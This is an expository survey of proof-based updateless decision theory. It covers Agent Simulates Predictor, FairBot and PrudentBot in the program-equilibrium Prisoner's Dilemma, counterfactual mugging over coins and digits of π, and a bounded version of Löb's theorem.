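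*Agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* gives a formal version in which each side is stronger than the other in one respect. One side searches all the proofs of PA, however long, while the other searches only proofs of up to some large number N of symbols but uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is stronger because it proves that PA is sound, which PA can't do. The agent looks for proofs that an action leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and acts on the first proof it finds. The predictor fills the box if it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes before it finds one that the agent two-boxes.

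Suppose first that the agent has ZFC and the predictor has PA:

1. The agent's search has a limit, so PA can prove what the agent does by tracing its run.
2. ZFC can show this, and it also proves that PA is sound. So ZFC has a short proof that the agent one-boxes exactly when PA proves that it does, which is exactly when the predictor fills the box.
3. ZFC therefore proves that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000. If ZFC is sound, the agent finds no proof of anything better, so it one-boxes.
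4. The predictor traces the agent's run and fills the box. The trace may be very long, but the predictor's search has no limit.

Now swap the two systems, so that the agent has PA and the predictor has ZFC:

1. The predictor's search has a limit, so PA can prove what the predictor does.
2. If the predictor fills the box, PA proves that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. That is the first outcome on the agent's list, so the agent two-boxes.
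3. If the predictor leaves the box empty, PA proves that two-boxing leads to $1,000. PA is sound, so the agent finds no proof of anything better and two-boxes again.
4. ZFC has a short proof of all this. The predictor finds that the agent two-boxes, and leaves the box empty.

A program that always returns "one box" would get the million from this predictor, because ZFC can easily prove what the program does. One commenter thought the agent's choice might still be defensible, since PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent has no reason to trust the predictor. The same commenter worried, though, that PA proves one-boxing would yield $0 but not that it would yield $1,000,000. If PA had proved both or neither, we would at least have a sign that something was wrong with the counterfactual. Instead, the agent gets one definite answer about the action it rejects, as it did in Fallenstein's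 problem with three outcomes.

### Attempts at a repair

The post *agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, which credits its idea to Jessica Taylor, shows that the limit on proof length doesn't cause the problem. The side with PA now gets as an extra axiom every true statement of the form "all numbers n have property φ", where a finite calculation can check φ for any given n. The consistency of PA is one such statement. Searching for proofs in this system requires a second-level oracle, which can answer questions about programs that use a halting oracle. The other side gets an ordinary halting oracle for ZFC.

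The agent still one-boxes if it has ZFC and the predictor has the second-level oracle, and still two-boxes if it has the oracle and the predictor has ZFC. The construction makes the problem cleaner but doesn't solve it.

The limited predictor problem, from March 2012, is easier. The predictor runs the agent for N steps. If the agent hasn't finished by then, the predictor assumes it will two-box. Slepnev's oracle agent solves this problem if N is large enough. The agent leaves the difficult computation to the oracle, which answers immediately, so the agent provably finishes in time. S can then prove that the prediction matches the action.

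An agent without an oracle has to find a proof about the world within N steps, before the predictor stops watching. If N is a large random number, the agent will fail. Any such proof has to include the world program, which contains N, and writing down N takes about log N symbols. The proof is therefore longer than log N symbols, and an exhaustive search for it takes more than N steps.

If N is enormous but has a short definition, such as a tower of exponents, the proof can also be short. An agent can then succeed if it reasons about both its action and its running time, and makes sure it finishes before the predictor stops. This suggests a more general kind of agent, which chooses how long to think the same way it chooses what to do.

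In Drescher's problem, though, the agent doesn't necessarily lose by thinking too long. It could work out the prediction and then ignore it, and a predictor that could prove it would do so would fill the box. Slepnev's agents can't ignore the prediction because they act on whatever their search finds.

### Is the problem fair?

Slepnev counted Agent Simulates Predictor among the "slightly unfair" problems. When the problem is written in provability logic, the agent's action appears inside a □, so the problem is not provably extensional and the optimality theorem for modal UDT doesn't apply.

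Newcomb's problem also rewards agents according to a prediction, but there the prediction always matches the action. In Drescher's problem, the way the agent reaches its decision can prevent the predictor from predicting it. This difference explains why the earlier proofs fail, but it doesn't excuse the agent. The predictor doesn't arbitrarily penalize the agent's code, and it would pay any agent that it could show to be a one-boxer.

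A solution would also be of practical use in bargaining, where a person often has to guess what a cleverer opponent will do, and the opponent may know exactly how the person reasons. If the same players meet many times, the predictor can learn from the agent's past choices. An agent that regularly one-boxes will then get the million whatever its code is, so the repeated problem looks fair.

An agent could first identify the kind of problem it faces and then use a decision theory suited to it. If such an agent did well in both Drescher's problem and ordinary ones, there would be little reason to dismiss Drescher's problem as unfair. But the agent would have to recognise the problem before its knowledge of the prediction affected its choice, and doing well there might make it do worse in other problems. Nobody has shown that an agent can avoid this trade-off.

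### FairBot and PrudentBot

A different approach is to write a program specifically for the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes CliqueBot, which cooperates only with opponents whose source code is identical to its own. Two CliqueBots cooperate, but adding a comment to one makes both defect. Programs that run each other's code avoid this problem but may never finish, because each waits for the other's answer.

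FairBot, one of the "modal agents" that Barasz and colleagues studied in 2014, avoids both problems. It cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If PA is sound, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with a player who defects.

FairBot cooperates with itself, though this is less obvious because it has to prove that it cooperates before it can cooperate. It is in the same position as the program that returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1. As *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) shows, Löb's theorem guarantees that the proof exists, so FairBot finds it.

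The argument also works for two FairBots with different source code. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates and B the statement that the second does, so that A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A. If PA proves "A and B", it proves each of them, and both programs cooperate. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B".

Another way to picture the result is that FairBot cooperates with everybody at rank 0, and at each later rank cooperates if its opponent has cooperated at every lower rank. In repeated games, this strategy is called "grim trigger": a player cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for ever.

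FairBot's weakness is that it also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everybody. It gets 2 from that game and could safely have taken 3. PrudentBot adds a second test. It cooperates only if both of these hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

The second test identifies opponents that will punish a defector. CooperateBot fails it, so PrudentBot defects and gets 3. FairBot passes, but only because the test uses PA+1. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can't prove that no such proof exists, but PA+1 can, because it includes the axiom that PA is consistent.

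PrudentBot passes its own second test for the same reason. When it plays against itself or FairBot, only the first test remains, and Löb's theorem again yields mutual cooperation.

Even so, PrudentBot isn't the best possible player. TrollBot cooperates with an opponent if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. A player can gain TrollBot's cooperation only by letting itself be exploited by DefectBot. So no program can both avoid ever being exploited and gain the cooperation of every opponent that is willing to cooperate with somebody.

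### Why a utility maximiser fares badly against FairBot

FairBot and PrudentBot have no utility function. Their code doesn't mention the payoffs, and they never work out what would follow from each of their actions. This protects them from spurious counterfactuals, but somebody must already know that the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma and which action counts as cooperating. FairBot's rule doesn't help with choosing between $5 and $10, whereas Slepnev's agents use the same code for that choice and for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

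FairBot never cooperates with an agent that has the chicken rule, even though the agent would benefit from mutual cooperation. FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof in PA that the agent cooperates. Such a proof would mean that PA also proves the agent doesn't defect, and the chicken rule, which is meant to keep the agent's options open, would then make the agent defect. If PA is sound, no such proof exists, so FairBot defects.

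Modal UDT has no explicit chicken rule, but the ranks show that it does no better. Suppose it uses PA and considers cooperating before defecting:

| Rank | Implication modal UDT acts on | Modal UDT | FairBot | Modal UDT's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperating leads to 3 | cooperates | cooperates | 2 |
| 1 | defecting leads to 3 | defects | cooperates | 3 |
| 2 | defecting leads to 3 | defects | defects | 1 |
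| 3 | cooperating leads to 2 | cooperates | defects | 0 |
| 4 and above | none, so it takes the default | cooperates | defects | 0 |

From rank 4 on, each action has led to two different payoffs at lower ranks, so PA proves nothing useful about either action. Modal UDT cooperates by default and gets 0. It would get 1 if it defected by default. CooperateBot, which does no reasoning, gets 2 from FairBot. As in Drescher's problem, the agent's action appears inside a □. Giving modal UDT a stronger system such as PA+1 only delays the same pattern by one rank.

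### The opponent who claims nine dollars

FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof, but an opponent can also do well without proving anything. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* gives an example in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote, in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing.

The agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human doesn't know in detail how UDT works, but has heard that it is a powerful predictor. The human writes 9, reasoning that the agent will foresee this and settle for the remaining dollar.

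A proof-based UDT agent can prove that the human writes 9, so it can also prove that writing 1 pays $1 and that writing 0 or any number above 1 pays nothing. It writes 1, and the human gets $9. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that being better at predicting leaves a player worse off.

The proof-based agent accepts such offers because it takes the human's number as a fact about the world. The human has already written 9, and no proof connects that number to what the agent writes. Most people who work on UDT agree that an ideal agent should refuse, so that a human who understood it would ask for less. If the agent were known to write 5 whatever happened, the human would do best to write 5 as well.

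The human's approach isn't a good general strategy either, because it depends on the opponent giving way. Two players who both write 9 get nothing.

### Program equilibrium

Game theorists began studying programs that read each other's code before UDT was proposed. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, trace the idea of program equilibrium to Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 work. Each player submits a program, which reads the other player's program and then acts. A pair of programs is in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

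In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. It is still an equilibrium when players submit programs, because a player facing DefectBot can do no better than defect. Two CliqueBots are also in equilibrium, and so are two FairBots. If one player replaces FairBot with a program that defects, the other player's FairBot defects too, and the first player's payoff drops from 2 to 1.

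Critch, Dennis and Russell, who named the field "open-source game theory" in 2022, studied programs that search for proofs only up to a length k. Their version of FairBot is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which cooperates with itself if k is large enough. They left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

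With no limit on proof length, both searches succeed at rank 0, so DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. From rank 1 on, both searches fail and the actions are reversed. A length limit makes the bots' actions harder to determine, because a proof that a search has failed may be too long to find.

Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem by exploiting a symmetry. Their formal system is PA with names for the two actions, plus an axiom that one name stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The proof then runs as follows:

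1. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
2. The same exchange turns DupocBot's code into CupodBot's. It also turns "CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot", which DupocBot tries to prove, into "DupocBot defects against CupodBot", which CupodBot tries to prove.
3. So either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeed, DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. If both fail, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.
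4. The system is sound, so DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. Both searches must therefore fail.

DupocBot exploits CupodBot for every value of k. The team checked this in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. The result holds for their particular system, whereas Critch, Dennis and Russell had only listed conditions that a suitable system should meet.

Real competitors often use cruder methods. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a participant in an open-source Prisoner's Dilemma tournament recalls that many entrants searched the opponent's code for a string that meant "I will cooperate with you". A program could contain the string and defect anyway. The participant admits that the method doesn't quite make sense, but thinks it might be better than nothing when there is little time to analyse the other program.

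The same weakness can affect a program that uses proofs but can't see all of its opponent's code. Duclaux and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that receives a probability for each program it might be facing. It cooperates if the programs that provably cooperate have a high enough total probability. It can be exploited because the actual opponent may be a defector that looks the same as those programs. If both players can change what their programs do without the other noticing, the only outcomes of pure equilibria are those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

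Even with full access to each other's code, the players can't tell from it which equilibrium to choose. In the number-naming game, suppose one program writes 9 if it can prove that the other writes 1, and writes 10 otherwise. The other writes 1 if it can prove that the first writes 9, and writes 10 otherwise. By Löb's theorem, they write 9 and 1, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program. But we can write a similar pair for an even split, with 5 in place of both numbers. If one player submits the first program from the 9 and 1 pair and the other submits a program from the even-split pair, neither program can prove what it needs to, so both write 10 and both players get nothing.

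Löb's theorem lets the programs carry out a split that their programmers have already agreed on, but it doesn't help them choose one. Slepnev's agents would have to choose a split themselves when the players have unequal payoffs.

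## Are these agents really updateless?

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent loses the million because it works out the prediction and then acts on it. UDT is meant to avoid losses of this kind when the agent learns something by observation. But the agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* is a function A() with no argument, so it never observes anything it could update on. Newcomb's problem and the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma therefore test only the idea that an agent controls every copy of its algorithm at once, and not the idea that gave the theory its name, which is that an agent shouldn't update on what it observes.

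### From outputs to policies

To test that idea, we can give A an argument x that stands for what the agent observes. We then have to decide what the agent is choosing, and Dai gave two answers. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) describes both. The 2009 version, now called UDT1, looks for the best output Y for the input X it has received. It uses a function M(X, Y, E) that gives the probability of the execution histories E if the algorithm returns Y on X.

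In the corrected version, UDT1.1, the function is M(f, E), where f is a policy that maps every possible input to an output. The agent finds the best policy f* without using its input X, then reads X and returns f*(X).

Dai had assumed that an agent that chose each output well would end up with the best policy. He corrected this in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* (2010), after finding an apparent counterexample. One copy of an agent receives the input 1 and another receives the input 2, and each must return A or B. If the letters differ, each copy gets $10. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

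In UDT1, the copy with input 1 has to guess what the algorithm returns on input 2, and its own output doesn't determine that. If M leads the first copy to expect B from the second, and the second to expect A from the first, they return A and B and collect the money, but then whoever wrote M has coordinated them. UDT1.1 compares four policies, two of which give different letters for the two inputs and earn $20 in total. The copies choose the same one of those two as long as they break ties in the same way, for example alphabetically.

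The problem also arises without a tie. Suppose an experimenter tells each of two players which of two buttons to press. They win $500 each if both obey, $100 each if only one does, and nothing if neither does. Obeying is the best policy, but if the players receive different instructions, a player who considers only one of the two instructions learns nothing about the response to the other.

The same correction works in the proof search. Let "A=f" mean that A(x)=f(x) for every possible observation x:

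```
def A(x):
    for each policy f:                      # chicken rule
        if S proves "A≠f":
            return f(x)
    for each policy f:
        find some u for which S proves "A=f ⇒ U()=u"
        if there is no such u, give up
    let f be the policy with the largest u
    return f(x)
```

Slepnev's proof also works here. Every call to A checks the same policies in the same order, whatever x is. If S disproved any policy, every call would follow the first one that S disproved, and S would have proved something false. A sound S therefore proves at most one utility for each policy. In the letter game, S derives the utilities 0, 20, 20 and 0 from the text of U, and the copies receive the money.

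If the agent searched over single outputs instead, it would get nothing, because both calls would return the same letter. The proof is by induction on the ranks of provability logic. At rank 0, every □ is true, so the calls match. If they match at every lower rank, their searches give the same results, so they match at the next rank too. PA therefore proves A(1)=A(2), and hence that either letter yields $0. Matching helped the copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but here the agent wins only if the two calls return different letters.

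### Paying for a coin that has already landed

The standard test of updatelessness is Nesov's counterfactual mugging, restated in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009). Omega has tossed a fair coin. It came up tails, so Omega asks the agent for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent knows all this.

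The world program contains both sides of the coin:

```
def U():
    pays = (A("tails") == "pay")
    tails = -100 if pays else 0
    heads = 10000 if pays else 0
    return (tails + heads) / 2
```

From this text, S proves that a policy of paying on tails leads to (10,000 − 100)/2 = 4,950 and that a policy of refusing leads to 0, so the agent pays. The response to "heads" makes no difference, so UDT1 would pay as well.

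An agent that updated on seeing tails would ignore the heads branch, compare −100 with 0 and keep its money. The oracle agent doesn't do this because it evaluates the same U() whatever it sees, and uses the observation only to look up what its policy prescribes. The programmer wrote the factor of one half into U(). Slepnev has described his version of UDT as having no probabilities, only a utility function over combined outcomes.

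The usual argument for paying in counterfactual mugging is that anyone would have agreed to the arrangement before the coin toss. Nesov accepted this for an ideal agent but was less sure about people, whose preferences may change once they see the coin. Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* separates this case from problems where the agent gains from an updateless choice even by its present estimate. In counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes exist, so the case for paying depends entirely on the prior.

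### Paying for a digit of π

Nesov's 2009 post replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of π. The digit is 8, which is even, so Omega asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent that would have paid had the digit been even.

```
def U():
    pays = (A("even") == "pay")
    if digit(10000) is even:
        return -100 if pays else 0
    return 10000 if pays else 0
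```

Someone who doesn't know the digit might value a policy of paying at $4,950 by averaging the two outcomes. But S can compute the digit, so it proves that the second return line is never reached. S then proves that paying yields −100 and refusing yields 0, so the agent refuses.

Agents in this model ignore observations but not theorems. Slepnev later called PA itself "updateful" because proving a sentence is a way of learning it. He suspected that PA might be no better than probabilities as a foundation for updateless reasoning, but he had no idea what could replace first-order logic.

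The refusal looks less costly if the program uses the 10,001st digit, which is 5. S then proves that paying yields 10,000, so the agent responds to "even" by paying, and Omega gives it the $10,000. The agent seems to win either way, because it pays only when the message "even" is false.

It wins because this Omega only passes a message to A, and A can check the message against the code of U. In the test Nesov had in mind, Omega instead alters the agent's code so that it calculates an even digit, and then looks at whether the altered agent pays. An agent that refuses whenever it calculates an even digit fails that test, so it gets nothing when the digit is really odd.

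Dai objected that this test has no objective result. Running a program on the input "even" has a definite outcome, but what the program would do if the digit itself were even depends on how Omega makes the change. He asked how Omega would handle a problem in which 0 was odd. Nesov thought this change would be harder to make, because so much else depends on 0 being even, but not different in principle.

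Even the digit of π is hard to change in an agent that searches for proofs. No line of its code stores the digit, and if the digit is actually odd, adding the axiom "the digit is even" to S would make S inconsistent. S would then prove every statement, including that the agent does not choose the first policy on its list. The altered agent would play chicken by choosing that policy, so Omega's prediction would depend on the order of the list.

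Suppose instead that Omega picks the position of the digit at random and tells the agent only that the digit is even. The world program now averages over positions. If half of the digits in the range are even, S again proves that paying yields 4,950, and the agent pays. The agent treats a digit of π like a coin flip only when the programmer has put the alternatives into U.

### The case for ignoring a theorem

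Slepnev's argument for paying appears in the comments on Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012). Suppose an AI cannot yet compute the digit but has to write a program P that will face the mugging with all the computing power it needs. All that matters about P is whether it pays when asked, so choosing P amounts to accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 on one parity and loses $100 on the other. An AI that gives each parity a probability of one half will accept the bet and write a P that pays. If a good decision theory always does what it would have committed itself to doing, the AI should also pay after it has computed the digit.

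*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), which Slepnev wrote after discussions with Paul Christiano and others, describes the same conflict between two agents. A "stupid" agent that can't compute the digit should pay, and a "smart" agent that finds the digit obvious should refuse. But a stupid agent that had to write a smart agent would program it to pay.

The smart agent should still calculate a digit of π if Omega offers an ordinary bet on it, and bet accordingly. The workshop proposed that the agent choose a program to run next, judging it by a weighted set of theories that may include inconsistent ones. The chosen program can calculate the digit when that is useful.

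It is hard to say how much mathematics an agent should disregard. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* (2012), Slepnev asks whether an agent should keep accepting bargains that help its copies in worlds where 2+2=5. A commenter suggested that a mathematical fact can serve as a coin only if it is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. If the coin were as simple as 1≠1, the agent would have known the result beforehand and would never have committed to pay. This sets a rough limit, which depends on what the agent or its creator had worked out at the start.

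### The case for accepting it

Nesov objects that an agent learns different things from observations and theorems. After a coin toss, the agent learns which branch it is in, and the other branch still has value. If the agent instead proves that the digit is even, it learns that there is no odd branch, so it has no reason to pay $100 for the sake of that branch.

Dai's post tests this with two agents, one that wants as many paperclips as possible and one that wants staples. Omega has computed the millionth digit of π and found it odd, so it has created a universe that can produce 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples, and put the paperclip agent in charge. Had the digit been even, the universe could have produced 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples, with the staples agent in charge. The staples agent asks for control. It argues that before either agent knew the digit, both would have agreed to swap,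 since a half chance of 10²⁰ is better than a half chance of 10¹⁰.

Nesov at first said that the paperclip agent should keep everything, because both agents can compute the digit and use it when they coordinate, so the loser has nothing to offer. Dai asked what the paperclip agent should do if Omega had let it rewrite itself before it could compute the digit. Rewriting itself to honour the swap then seems right. Nesov admitted he was confused, and compared the problem to Agent Simulates Predictor, where an agent also does worse because it takes too much into account.

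Dai gives the practical example of two people with different goals who are building an AI together. They could fix the weight of each person's goals now, or let the AI set the weights later, when it knows how efficiently it can serve each of them. The second method uses more information, but one of them may then lose a bargain that both would have accepted without that information.

### Committing too early

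By 2023, Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory and was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists the problems he had hoped to solve. One is that nobody knows how to make the obvious idea of updatelessness about logic work, particularly when agents race to commit themselves. In the number-naming game, a player may gain by settling on 9 before working out what the other player will write. If the other has settled on 5 in the same way, both get nothing. A faster computer doesn't help, because each player is trying to commit after less reasoning than the other.

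The other puzzles on Dai's list are these:

- People seem to care about themselves in particular, while UDT's utility function has no place for "me".
- UDT treats different ways of reasoning about one's own existence as different preferences, but doesn't say where those preferences come from.
- If a few causal decision theorists hide in a population of UDT agents, they do better in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas with random partners.
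- Games are more confusing for UDT agents in general than for causal ones.
- UDT agents can read their own source code, and people can't, so it is unclear how people should reason about their correlations with others.
- There is no agreed definition of logical conditionals or counterfactuals, and no guarantee that a definition would lead to sensible decisions.

Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) argues that commitments are difficult because they involve a trade-off. An agent that lets its action depend on a piece of information can respond better to what it learns, but others may exploit that dependence. Which effect is larger depends on the agent's prior, so agents with different priors may make commitments that clash. Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it responds to news as its earlier self would have wanted.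 Soto agreed, but pointed out that the earlier self still has to decide which information to use.

A commenter on Soto's post proposed ignoring observations but accepting the results of calculations, which is what the oracle agent does. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, so a race to commit early should end sensibly. It would lose money in a mugging over a digit of π. The commenter doubted that this would come up often, but Soto thought equivalent situations might arise in bargaining. Drescher's problem also counts against the proposal, because the agent there loses $999,000 by accepting the result of a calculation, and the problem doesn't require anyone to imagine that π is different.

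### Can an updateless agent learn?

Demski, in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), raises a doubt about ordinary coins too. Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week. If paying once is right, UDT implies that paying for ever is right, since the sums are the same each time. Demski suspects that many readers will begin to doubt this as the weeks go by and may feel foolish by the hundredth. For readers who would still happily pay, Demski replaces the coin with a digit of π.

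An agent with a broad prior may never learn what world it is in. Suppose its prior assigns equal probability to two worlds. One is Earth, where it will face one counterfactual mugging, and the other is inhabited by lizards who reward agents for having an updating policy. If the lizards pay more than $4,950, the agent refuses to pay Omega, even after living on Earth for years. The oracle agent would do the same if its world program averaged over both worlds. Demski considers requiring the agent to eventually update on each fact it learns, but does not fully endorse this rule.

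The standard reply is that an agent that updates would want to rewrite itself to stop updating. Demski answers that nobody has proved that a UDT agent wouldn't rewrite itself too, and that one with a poor prior might well see the problem and change. A commenter on Demski's post thought that a reasonable prior would give such lizards very little weight, and that finding a reasonable prior was a task for philosophy rather than learning.

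A property "tiles" if an agent that has it would build successors that have it too. Demski argues in *Understanding Trust* (2025) that a desirable property is unlikely to tile by itself. A proof that the property tiles will rely on other features of the agent, and the successors must have those features too.

*Weird Random Newcomb Problem* describes a case where a program and its programmer seem to disagree. Omega picks a program at random and fills the opaque box if that program one-boxes when told that Omega picked it. The player is also a program, and is told whether Omega picked it. A commenter reduces the problem to two programs, b and c. When told that Omega picked it, one of them one-boxes and the other two-boxes. Otherwise, both programs two-box.

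Suppose the programmer is writing b. If b one-boxes on learning that Omega picked it, b averages (1,000,000 + 1,000)/2 = $500,500. If b two-boxes, c one-boxes, and b averages (1,000 + 1,001,000)/2 = $501,000, so the programmer should make b two-box. But once b learns that Omega picked it, b seems to face the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where one-boxing pays more.

An agent that chooses policies by proof agrees with the programmer if S's only information about c is that it does the opposite of b. But if c is a separate program that S can prove will two-box, one-boxing is worth $500,500 and two-boxing $1,000, so the agent one-boxes. Choosing a whole policy doesn't settle the matter, because the answer depends on whether c's output changes with b's or stays fixed.

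## Can a computable or uncertain agent do the same?

Most of the agents described so far need an oracle, which no computer has. Slepnev's 2010 agent does not, because it ignores proofs longer than N symbols. This limit does no harm in Newcomb's problem, because the agent makes the same choice for any N comfortably above the length of the natural proofs.

Choosing N is harder for a world that nobody has analysed. If U calculates for a trillion steps before it fills the boxes, the natural proofs may have to trace every step, and an agent with N set to a million would then find nothing. Slepnev called such a limit a "magic constant" in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. A very high N is impractical because, with an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 symbols to check.

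The limit on proof length can also decide what the agent does. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes CupodBot, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. If the opponent always defects and the limit is 10 characters, CupodBot finds no proof and cooperates. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

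### Searching for lower bounds

The lower-bound agent in *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, from January 2012, also has a limit:

```
def A():
    for t steps:
        search for proofs of "A()=a ⇒ U()≥u", where u is a fraction
    return the a that goes with the largest u found
```

Suppose the search found a proof that two-boxing yields at least a billion dollars. This would be the highest bound, so the agent would two-box. But two-boxing pays only $1,000, so S would have proved something false. If S is sound, it therefore has no such proof short enough for the search to find. S may have longer proofs of the same statement, because it can eventually trace the agent's run and prove A()≠2, from which the statement follows, but the search ends before it reaches them.

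Bounds that are too low do no harm, because the agent drops them when it finds higher ones. The agent therefore one-boxes in Newcomb's problem if t is large enough.

The agent has no explicit chicken rule, but its search has the same effect. If S proved A()≠1 early, it could prove A()=1 ⇒ U()≥u for any u in a few more lines. The agent would soon find a bound above every real payoff and take an action that S had ruled out. A sound S therefore can't rule out an action early enough for this to happen.

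A commenter suggested also looking for upper bounds, and acting once the ranges for the different actions no longer overlapped. The post's author had tried this first and found a flaw. If S quickly proves A()≠1, it can also prove that one-boxing yields exactly $0. The ranges are then $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so the agent two-boxes, which makes A()≠1 true. The upper bound therefore reintroduces the pessimistic error, which an explicit chicken rule would prevent.

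### Payoffs that are real numbers

The post was mainly meant to address real-valued payoffs, which the agent with a halting oracle can't handle. That agent finds one payoff for each action and picks the action with the largest. It can easily compare whole numbers or fractions, but a real number can have infinitely many digits, so the agent has to work from a definition of the number.

Let T be a program that takes a whole number as input, and let x be the sum of 1/2ⁿ over every input n on which T never halts. An agent with a halting oracle can calculate x to any precision. Suppose action 1 has utility x and action 2 has utility y, defined the same way from another program. The agent can calculate both numbers more and more precisely until they differ, but if they are equal, the comparison never ends. The agent can't use its oracle to check whether the comparison will end, because the comparison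 itself uses the oracle, and a halting oracle works only for programs that don't use one.

The definitions also cause a problem, because "the value of U()" itself defines a real number, and S proves A()=1 ⇒ U()=U(), which gives no information about the payoff. For whole numbers, we can rule out such empty answers by requiring the agent to find a numeral, such as 1000, but real numbers have no comparable standard names.

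Using fractions as lower bounds avoids both problems. If action 1 yields π and action 2 yields 3.14, the agent can choose action 1 once it proves that action 1 yields at least 3.141. However, there is no largest fraction below π, so a search for the best bound would never end on its own. The agent needs the limit t, which may stop the search too soon if the two utilities are very close.

Slepnev hoped someone could remove the limit. He wondered whether an agent could compare payoffs without naming them, by proving that if one-boxing leads to some unknown utility, two-boxing leads to less. He doubted this exact form would work. Karl's result about agents that always return an error shows that one natural way to remove the limit fails, even with a stronger oracle.

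### Löb's theorem for bounded proofs

Many results about agents with oracles depend on Löb's theorem, which places no limit on the length of proofs. Let □ₖP mean that S has a proof of P with at most k symbols. The theorem can fail if □ₖ replaces □ for a fixed k. If P is false and S is sound, then S can prove ¬□ₖP through a finite check of every string of up to k symbols. S therefore proves □ₖP → P, although it doesn't prove P.

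Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, found a version that works for a whole family of statements. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Then:

If S proves "for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)", then there is a number K such that S proves "for all k > K, p(k)".

The assumption is stronger than before because a single proof has to cover every k. The bounded theorem works because k can be written in S in about log k symbols, and a proof of P → Q of length a can be combined with a proof of P of length b into a proof of Q only slightly longer than a + b. When k is large, applying a general argument about all k to a particular k therefore takes far fewer than k symbols.

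FairBotₖ cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates, and defects otherwise. Let p(k) be the statement "FairBotₖ cooperates with itself". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBotₖ finds it and cooperates, so □ₖp(k) → p(k) holds for every k. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, FairBotₖ therefore cooperates with itself whenever k is large enough. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what FairBotₖ does against itself, and without hints all of them got it wrong at first. Most people expect both searches to run out without finding a proof, so that both programs defect. The same theorem shows that two copies of CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects, defect against each other when their proof limit is large enough.

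The two players can have different code and different limits. They cooperate if each is designed to cooperate when it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and if both limits are high enough. Each player's limit also has to grow with the length of its opponent's code, because longer programs take longer proofs.

This makes one kind of cooperation possible without an oracle. It doesn't give the agent a way to compare two actions, and Löbian arguments can still mislead an agent whose proofs are bounded, as in Eisenstat's example. Some agents are also harder to turn into bounded versions. PrudentBot, for example, relies on a proof that another program's search fails, and if that search is bounded, the proof may have to go through every string the search checks. Critch and colleagues said it was unclear whether existing results in logic were enough to give bounded versions of all the modal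 agents.

### Conditioning on an action that won't happen

An agent that can't find a proof in time could still estimate how likely each payoff is. It would then choose the action with the highest conditional expected utility:

E(U | A=a) = Σ u · P(U=u and A=a) / P(A=a)

This is closer to Dai's original proposal, which used probabilities, and it doesn't require a proof about every action. But the formula divides by P(A=a), so it is undefined if that probability is 0.

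If the probabilities respect logic completely, every theorem has probability 1. PA proves the output of any program that halts, so every action that a computable agent rejects has probability 0. The expected payoff of such an action is therefore undefined, whereas in the version based on proofs, S could prove any payoff for it. In both versions, the agent can't use what it knows about itself to work out what would have happened if it had acted differently.

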